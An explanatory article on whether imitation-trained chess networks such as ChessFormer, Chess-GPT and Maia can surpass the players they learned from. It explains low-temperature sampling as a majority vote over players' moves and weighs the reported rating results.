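Beating the average contributor is easier than transcending, which means beating the best one. If three players have rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, a model with a reward of 0.6 beats their average of 0.5 but doesn't transcend. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, also describes a harder standard, which compares the model with the best person for each question. In chess, the model would have to play as well as a team that let its best player for each position choose the move.

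Transcendence also doesn't require finding moves that no contributor would find, and Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of such moves. Someone could beat everyone in a chess club just by blundering less, without playing any move that surprised the other members.

### Why sampling the forecast isn't enough

The simplest way to get moves from a network is to draw them at random using its unchanged predicted probabilities, which is called sampling at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network sampled this way can't transcend if it has learned these probabilities perfectly and if, in every position, the recorded move is equally likely to come from any of the k players.

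The proof is short. Under these assumptions, the perfect forecast q is the average of the players' probabilities. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the forecast's reward in any position is the average of the players' rewards there. Averaging over the test positions gives

R(q) = (1/k) × [R(π₁) + … + R(πₖ)] ≤ max(R(π₁), …, R(πₖ))

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. With players at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the network gets exactly 0.5.

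A similar limit applies over whole games, even if the network infers from earlier moves who is playing. Multiplying its forecasts for all the moves it makes in a game gives the average, over the players, of the probability that each would have made all of those moves. Sampling at temperature 1 is therefore equivalent to picking one player at random to play the whole game, at least if the opponent's moves give no hint about who is playing, so the expected score is still the average of the players' expected scores.

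### Turning the forecast into a vote

Lowering the temperature makes likely moves more likely and unlikely ones less so. In practice, software divides the network's scores by the temperature τ before converting them into probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

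q_τ(y | x) = q(y | x)^(1/τ) / [sum over all moves z of q(z | x)^(1/τ)]

Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and each makes their own distinct blunder the other 60%. A predictor of their moves then gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.04 for each blunder, so the best move now has 57% of the total.

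| Temperature | Best move | Each of the three blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

If the best move has a reward of 1 and the blunders have a reward of 0, each of the three players has an expected reward of 0.4 in this position. The network's expected reward is also 0.4 at temperature 1, but it is higher at any lower temperature.

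Zhang and colleagues compare the predictor to a novice in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players, who shout out the moves they recommend at every turn. The novice plays whichever move is loudest. The players all blunder sometimes, but usually not at the same time, so the novice plays better than any of them.

They call this a majority vote, although the winning move only has to be more common than any other. Each recorded move counts as one vote. In the example, each player's favourite move is a blunder, so the best move would get no votes if each player voted only for their favourite. A network trained on only one of the three players and sampled near temperature zero would always blunder. The vote works because the players make the same good moves but different mistakes.

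Zhang and colleagues prove that if always playing the most probable move beats the best player, so does sampling at every temperature below some threshold. Their proof uses an unusual temperature formula, which applies exponentials to the probabilities instead of the network's scores. In the example, that formula would give the best move 29% at temperature 1 instead of leaving it at 40%. Both formulas converge on the most probable move as the temperature approaches zero, so the result holds for the usual formula too.

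### When players share a mistake

Now suppose all three players make the same blunder 60% of the time. At temperature 1, the network plays the best move 40% of the time, as before. At 0.5 this falls to 31%, and near zero the network always blunders. It then plays this position worse than any of the three players, and adding more players like them wouldn't help.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys results about when groups make better decisions than individuals. In the original theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, independent voters choose between a right option and a wrong one. Adding voters helps if each is right more than half the time and hurts if each is right less than half the time. The three chess players can do well despite being right only 40% of the time because their mistakes are split among several moves.

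Training a model to agree with its own most common answer doesn't correct a shared mistake either. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses a method that has a model answer one question many times and rewards it for matching its most common answer. If the model starts by giving the same wrong answer at least 75% of the time, and answers 32 times per round, that answer has at least a 98% chance of staying the most common through ten rounds.

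Real chess players seem to share some of their mistakes but not others. Tang and colleagues found that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones, and suggest that this is because they are more random. But McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that blunders, which they defined as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, are partly predictable. Their network was better than simpler methods at predicting whether someone would blunder, and at identifying common positions in which a large share of players did. Still, players who blunder in the same position may not choose the same wrong move.

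The original Maia models output the most likely human move, which is in effect the players' vote. Their results suggest that the vote helps on balance. The model trained on 1100-rated players chose the same move as a fairly strong setting of Stockfish 42% of the time, compared with about 36% for players rated around 1100 and 41% for players rated around 1900. The comparison is rough because the model's figure covers positions from players at all the tested levels. Agreement with an engine is also an imperfect measure of strength, since one terrible move can do more harm than several slightly inferior ones.

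In 2025, more than 143,000 people voted on moves in an online chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player in the world, and held him to a draw. Carlsen said the crowd had played "very, very sound chess", though maybe not the "most enterprising options", according to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. One would expect such play from a process that removes mistakes without adding ideas. But the participants could discuss each move before voting, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, so they could correct one another, which the players in a training set can't do.

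Even scattered mistakes can make a network blunder at low temperature if it writes its moves one character at a time, as ChessFormer and Chess-GPT do. Lowering the temperature for each token separately isn't the same as lowering it for the whole output, as Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) point out in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*. Suppose the best move in the three-player example is Nf3 and the blunders are Qh5, Qg4 and Qe2. The first character is "N" with probability 40% and "Q" with probability 60%. Near temperature zero, the network almost always writes "Q" and blunders, even though Nf3 is twice as likely as any other move. Othello-GPT doesn't have this problem, because each of its tokens is a complete move.

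### A noisy expert and a team of specialists

Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature can produce perfect play from very imperfect records. Suppose the records come from a single expert who plays the best move 10% of the time and a random move the other 90%. If there are 30 possible moves, the best move has a probability of 10% + 90%/30 = 13%, and every other move has 3%. A network trained on these records would play perfectly near temperature zero.

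A team of specialists can produce the same forecast. Suppose all positions fall into ten groups, and each of ten players plays perfectly in a different group and at random in the other nine. In any position, one player always finds the best move and the other nine each find it one time in 30, so the move's average probability is again 13%. The network can then play perfectly in every group, although each player does so in only one. This counts as transcendence only if the test positions come from at least two groups, because otherwise one specialist would already play perfectly on the whole test.

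The results depend on strong assumptions:

- **Equal mixing:** in every position, the recorded move is equally likely to come from any of the players.
- **Shared coverage:** all the players face the same range of positions, and that range includes every possible position.
- **Unlimited data:** the network sees enough examples, and is flexible enough, to learn the forecast exactly.

The two examples also assume that mistakes are completely random. Real beginners' mistakes follow patterns, such as taking a pawn without noticing that it is defended.

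Shared coverage, where the players in the records have all faced the same position, is unrealistic in chess. Zhang and colleagues note that it is very unlikely after about move 15. Usually only one player has reached a given position after that point, so there are no other players' moves to outvote a blunder. The network has to use what it learned from similar positions to estimate what others would have done. An accurate internal board probably helps with this, and if so, it matters for playing well as well as legally.

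One of their artificial experiments shows that a model can benefit from voting even when no two experts judge the same case. They generated 10,000 random points, each a list of 100 numbers, and a simple rule that sorted them into ten classes. Five simulated experts each used a distorted version of the rule, and each point was labelled by one expert chosen at random. A model trained on these labels still beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. But the model had the same simple form as the rule, which made the experts' errors much easier to average out than those of chess players.

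### Other ways to exceed the data

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered mistakes "skill denoising". It also describes "skill selection", in which a model relies on the contributor best suited to each case, and "skill generalization", in which it combines knowledge that no single contributor has in full.

They tested all three using about 54,500 facts about fictional people, places and things. They trained language models on short texts written by simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones. In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy was close to that of the experts at temperature 1.

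Selection requires contributors to supply more examples where they are more skilled. For two contributors a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 can transcend only if

average over x of [r(x, a) − r(x, b)] × [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

where g(a | x) is the probability that an example of case x comes from a. With equal mixing, the second bracket is always zero, which agrees with the earlier proof. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee transcendence. If a is better than b in every case, for example, no mixture of the two can beat a.

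In a made-up chess example, Ann finds the best move 80% of the time in openings and 40% of the time in endgames, while Bo does the reverse. On a test split equally between openings and endgames, each finds it 60% of the time. If Ann supplies three-quarters of the opening moves and Bo three-quarters of the endgame moves, a model that perfectly forecasts this mix plays the best move 70% of the time in both phases, without lowering the temperature. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy this way even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

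Game records offer fewer opportunities for selection, because players can't skip the parts of the game they play badly. Bo has to play an opening to reach an endgame. Cunningham argues that imitation works less well when people answer questions outside their expertise, which chess players constantly have to do.

Openings are a partial exception, since a player who specialises in one defence appears unusually often in positions that arise from it. If researchers started test games from many different openings, a network could play each one like its specialists. This wouldn't help from the normal starting position at temperature 1, because the network would in effect pick a specialist at random and play that person's whole game.

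Cunningham uses simple algebra to show how a model can combine knowledge. Suppose u, v and w are unknown numbers. One person learns that u + v + w = 8 and u − v + w = 4, which gives v = 2. Another learns that u + v + w = 8 and u + v − w = 6, which gives w = 1. Neither has enough information to find u − v − w. A model that learns from both people's records can work out that u = 5, and therefore that u − v − w = 2.

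Abreu and colleagues tested this route with questions that required two linked facts from different areas of expertise. Their model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering. This turned the problem into selection, because some expert knew each separate fact. Chess records could allow similar combinations, since one player might understand a certain arrangement of pawns and another a tactical trick, and some positions require both. But tests on fictional facts don't show how often a chess network would combine knowledge this way.

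Chess records also include the results of games, which a vote on moves does not use. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a network that learns from sequences of actions and their outcomes. When asked for a very good outcome, it can perform better than any example in its training data.

A similar method could correct the shared blunder. Suppose players win 60% of the time after the best move and 20% of the time after the blunder. Games with the best move and a win then make up 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the total, and games with the blunder and a win make up 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The best move is therefore twice as common as the blunder among won games, so a vote restricted to those games finds it. A chess network would need the result at the start of each record to use this method, but ChessFormer's records have it at the end, after the moves the network has to predict.

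Abreu and colleagues' framework leaves out "skill discovery", the development of abilities that no contributor had. Voting alone can't produce a new move in a given position, because a move that no player would ever choose there has probability zero at any temperature. A real network might give such a move a high probability by generalizing from other positions, but imitation training gives no particular reason to expect the move to be good.

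## How far chess models exceed the players in their records

Zhang and colleagues trained the ChessFormer networks to test whether voting can also make a network stronger than the players in its records when those records are real chess games.

### Three networks with rating caps

The three networks were trained only on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The game records contained no ratings, so researchers could not get stronger moves by giving the networks a higher rating as input.

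Zhang and colleagues rated the networks by having them play the chess engine Stockfish. To place Stockfish on the same rating scale as the players in the records, they first had it play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots. This gave ratings of 1552 for level 1, 1842 for level 3 and 2142 for level 5, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

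At a temperature of 0.001, the results were as follows.

| Rating cap | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Margin over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 | about 450 to 500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 | about 200 |
| 1500 | not above the cap | none |

The first two networks exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Their margins are large, since under the standard rating formula a player rated 450 points higher than an opponent should score about 93%, and one rated 200 points higher about 76%.

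Allowing five attempts helps little at the lowest temperature, because the model nearly always produces the same move. At higher temperatures, a second attempt often produces a different one. The rule therefore favours higher temperatures, if anything, which makes the advantage of the lowest temperature more convincing.

### Fewer blunders in a few positions

Zhang and colleagues also studied how the low temperature changes individual moves. They took 100 games that the network with the 1000 cap had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of the network's moves, about 38 per game, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1. They then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

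| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain from the lowest temperature is 2.15 percentage points per move, with little change in most positions and more than five points in some. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook to the queen, and every move except putting the rook on e4 loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the network increasingly chooses that move.

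This is consistent with a weak player who plays reasonably for most of a game and then loses it with one bad move. Avoiding a few such moves could raise a rating by hundreds of points, and it doesn't require much skill at finding the best move. Even at the lowest temperature, the network picks Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time.

The table can't show whether the low temperature removes the players' mistakes or the network's own. A network learns the players' habits imperfectly, so it gives some probability to moves that none of them would play, and lowering the temperature removes many of these mistakes too. But removing only the network's own mistakes should raise it to roughly the players' average level, not 450 points above the cap. The ratings are therefore better evidence for the vote than the move-by-move comparison.

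Zhang and colleagues write that the effect is "just denoising of errors" and that they have no evidence of novel abstract reasoning. They included this statement because they expected people worried about superintelligence to cite the work as evidence of a threat.

Lowering the temperature of several ordinary language models also improved their scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia articles. This shows that low temperatures help outside chess. The experiment didn't test for transcendence, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote the models' training text would have done.

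### Why the third network didn't beat its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-capped records weren't diverse enough. They hypothesize that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, a vote among 1000-rated players could reach a 1500 level by cancelling out their random mistakes, but a vote among 1500-rated players couldn't reach 2000 this way.

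To check this, they measured how much players' choices varied in the same position. If the position has n legal moves and a share p(y) of players chose move y, then

diversity = −[sum over moves y of p(y) × log₂ p(y)] / log₂ n

Move diversity is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The researchers sampled a million games from each set of records and averaged diversity over the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 2,700 to 3,200 per set. Diversity was highest with the 1000 cap and lowest with the 1500 cap, as the hypothesis predicts.

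That is a weak test of the explanation. The measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely recur. It also doesn't separate scattered mistakes from other kinds of variety. In a position with 20 legal moves, diversity is 0.23 whether the players split evenly between two good moves or between a good move and a blunder.

A simpler explanation is that a network of this size and training can't play much above 1500, whoever it learns from. The first two networks ended up about equally strong, although their caps were 300 points apart. If the third had the same limit, it would have failed to exceed its cap however diverse its records were. The three sets of records differ in both skill and diversity, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

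A better experiment would keep the cap fixed and change how much the players' mistakes overlap. Abreu and colleagues did something similar with their fictional facts by varying the number of simulated experts, since more experts spread the errors more evenly. The model's success with many experts supports the mechanism, but the experts' errors were independent by design, and Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

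A later test raises doubts about whether the third network fell short. In *CHSM8*, a report on a chess network that follows written descriptions of a playing style, Badanin (2026) tested a released copy of the 1500-capped ChessFormer in 1,000 games against Stockfish. The copy's rating was 1733 on Stockfish's scale.

Badanin's scale isn't the one used on Lichess, but its ratings can be roughly converted. Frisoni and colleagues list official ratings of about 1468 for Stockfish's level 1 and 2204 for level 5. Zhang and colleagues measured the same levels at 1552 and 2142 on Lichess. If Badanin's scale matches the official one, 1733 corresponds to about 1760 on Lichess, well above the cap.

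The two tests differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Badanin restricted the network to legal moves, so it couldn't lose by writing an illegal one. Judging by its file name, the copy also appears to have been trained for more than a million steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues list 100,000. But if longer training or a different rule about illegal moves can lift the third network above its cap, a lack of diversity wasn't holding it back.

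### How far to trust the ratings

With 300 games per network, chance could move a rating by about 60 points either way. Most of the information about strength comes from the games against Stockfish level 1, because near-certain losses provide little. A player rated 1450 should score about 36% against level 1, but only 9% against level 3 and 2% against level 5. The ratings of the Stockfish levels are also uncertain. Together these errors are too small to explain a margin of 450 points, and probably too small to explain one of 200.

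Some players may also have been stronger than their ratings, because ratings lag behind rapid improvement and strong players can lose games on purpose. If even one such player was stronger than ChessFormer, the network didn't surpass everyone in its records. It would still have surpassed nearly all of them, and a few underrated experts would have little influence on a vote among so many players.

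Newcomers are unlikely to be much of a problem, at least for the lowest cap. Lichess uses Glicko-2 ratings, which start at 1500 by default. A strong newcomer's rating mostly rises from there, so hardly any of that player's games would fall below 1000.

People playing online also often blunder because they are short of time, whereas ChessFormer plays without a clock. Frisoni and colleagues removed the fastest games from their collection because those games had high error rates. Badanin removed games expected to last under three minutes and cut off each remaining game once the player to move had less than 15 seconds left. Zhang and colleagues mention no such filter. ChessFormer may therefore surpass the players in its records partly because they were hurried, and the same players might do better with more time.

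The most serious uncertainty is that a model's measured rating depends on its opponent. In Badanin's tests against Stockfish, the 1500-capped ChessFormer rated 76 points higher than Maia-2. But when both played Badanin's own main network, Maia-2 scored 35% and ChessFormer less than 14%, which implies that Maia-2 is about 210 points stronger.

ChessFormer may do unusually well against weakened Stockfish. Frisoni and colleagues explain that Stockfish's lower levels look as far ahead as the higher ones but sometimes choose an inferior move at random. People don't make mistakes this way. Zhang and colleagues partly allowed for this by rating the Stockfish levels against the human-like Maia bots. But ChessFormer itself played only Stockfish, so rated games against people would be a better test.

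The result for the 1000 cap looks solid because its margin is larger than any of these problems could plausibly create. The result for the 1300 cap is probably right too, but a distortion as large as the one in Badanin's matches would erase it.

### Networks that learned from stronger players

Chess-GPT has the same size and vocabulary as ChessFormer but learned from better players. In Karvonen's main test, the 8-layer version scored 46% against Stockfish level 0, which he rates at about 1300. The 16-layer version scored 64%, which corresponds to a rating of about 1400. The average rating in the training games was 1690, so Chess-GPT seems to be weaker than the average player it learned from, and far weaker than the best ones.

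The two numbers come from different scales, but extending the rough conversion above to level 0 would put Chess-GPT at about 1530 on Lichess, still below 1690. Its measured strength also depends heavily on the test, which is a more serious complication.

| Test of the 16-layer Chess-GPT | Stockfish's rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 0.1 seconds per Stockfish move | about 1300 | 64% |
| Karvonen, 100,000 positions searched per Stockfish move | about 1300 | 69.6% |
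| Frisoni and colleagues, one illegal move loses the game | about 1300 | 54.1% |
| Badanin, only legal moves considered | 2000 | about 32%, for a rating of 1873 |

Under the rating formula, a 1400-rated player should score about 3% against a 2000-rated opponent, not 32%. The ban on illegal moves explains only part of the difference. When Frisoni and colleagues applied the same ban to their five strongest grandmaster copies of Chess-GPT, the average score against level 0 rose from 64% to 77%, a gain of about 110 rating points. The difference between 3% and 32% is more than 450 points.

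The rating formula may not suit networks that occasionally blunder. It assumes that a player's score falls steeply as opponents get stronger, but a network that blunders will lose some games to opponents of any strength. This lowers its rating against weak opponents more than against strong ones.

Chess-GPT doesn't refute the theory, because a vote can't remove the network's own mistakes, such as misplacing a piece or missing a simple capture. Stronger players make fewer mistakes for the vote to remove, so the network's own mistakes matter more.

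On the Lichess scale, the first two ChessFormers and Chess-GPT are all rated around 1500, although the players whose games they were trained on range from below 1000 to an average of 1690. This again suggests that the network limits playing strength. But training on stronger players' games seems to help somewhat, since Badanin's tests put Chess-GPT 140 points above the ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1500.

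Badanin's own networks show the same pattern at higher ratings. The first, with 210 million parameters, learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. It reached 1837 on Stockfish's scale, with a chess program ensuring every move was legal. It reached about 1700 in the first 5% of its training and improved slowly after that, so a shortage of games probably wasn't the main limit.

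Further training on 26 million games, each with at least one player rated 2200 or higher, raised the network's rating only to 1890. Badanin then made 14 copies of this network and trained each on the games of one famous player, such as Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura. The copies' ratings were between 1850 and 1910, hundreds of points below those of the players they imitated.

### What the Maia models add

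The Maia models receive the board position as input, so they don't have to work out where the pieces are from the move record. In the original set, the moves of the model trained on games by players rated 1100 matched Stockfish's about as often as those of players rated 1900 did. If matching an engine's moves is a fair measure of strength, this is another case of a model playing better than the weak players it was trained on.

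The later models can be set to imitate much stronger players, but then they play worse than the players they imitate. When Badanin set both players' ratings to 2800, Maia-2 played at 1657 and Maia-3 at 2271, about 1,100 and 500 points too low. The rating scales differ, but by much less than that.

Maia-2's rating input seems to make little difference at high ratings. The model scored 36% against Badanin's main network when set to 2000 and 35% when set to 2800.

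In *Chessformer*, a paper unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' ChessFormer, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe how they built Maia-3. They trained the network on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that every skill level was equally represented. Maia-3 takes the current board and the seven before it as input. In their test, it correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2.

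That gain of five percentage points in prediction accuracy comes with about 600 points of playing strength. Imperfect prediction may therefore account for much of the gap in strength between these networks and the strong players they imitate. The hardest moves to predict could be those that required the player to calculate several moves ahead, which these networks have to do without search.

### A network that learned from Stockfish

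In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the best-known transformer that plays chess without search. Frisoni and colleagues report that it reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, far above any of the models that imitate human players. This is not a case of transcendence, though it can easily look like one because the model's training material also came from Lichess games.

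The games supplied only the positions, however, and Stockfish scored the legal moves in each one. According to Mészáros and colleagues, it spent about 50 milliseconds on each move, or roughly 1.5 seconds per position. The network learned to predict those scores from a written description of the board, without using a move record or imitating human choices. Stockfish was much stronger than the people who had played the games.

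The transformer didn't surpass Stockfish, the engine it learned from, either. Frisoni and colleagues rate Stockfish's highest level at 3200 or more. The work shows that a transformer can learn much of an engine's skill and play well without search, but it provides no evidence about how much skill a network can learn from human move records.

In Badanin's tests, a version of this network with only 9 million parameters rated 2403, while his own network with 210 million parameters rated 1837, so size alone can't be what limits the models that imitate human players. The smaller network had the advantages of learning from the engine's answers and having direct access to the board. Maia-3 also had access to the board but learned only from human moves, and it reached 2271, so the engine's answers may account for less of the difference than they first appear to.

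### Later tests, and Othello

Two later projects used the ChessFormer networks but didn't repeat the experiment. Frisoni and colleagues tried all three networks as starting points for models that imitate grandmasters, and these models played slightly better when the starting network had a higher rating cap on its training games. Badanin used one of the networks as an opponent. A replication would have to train new networks on games with a rating cap and then rate them against people from the same pool.

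The newer models also give no evidence that learning from human records leads to play above expert level. In Badanin's October 2026 comparison, the strongest model that predicts human moves without search was Maia-3, rated 2271, well below the 2500 required for the grandmaster title. Maia-3 was also given the board position as well as the moves.

It remains an open question whether Othello models can outplay the players in their records. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT's moves were legal, not whether it could win. The synthetic version learned from random games, in which no legal move is favoured, so lowering the temperature would only make the network pick a legal move arbitrarily. In principle, lowering the temperature could make the championship version better than the people whose games trained it, by favouring the moves most of them would choose. But that network plays illegal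 moves so often that it would probably need to train on many more games before a test of its strength meant much.
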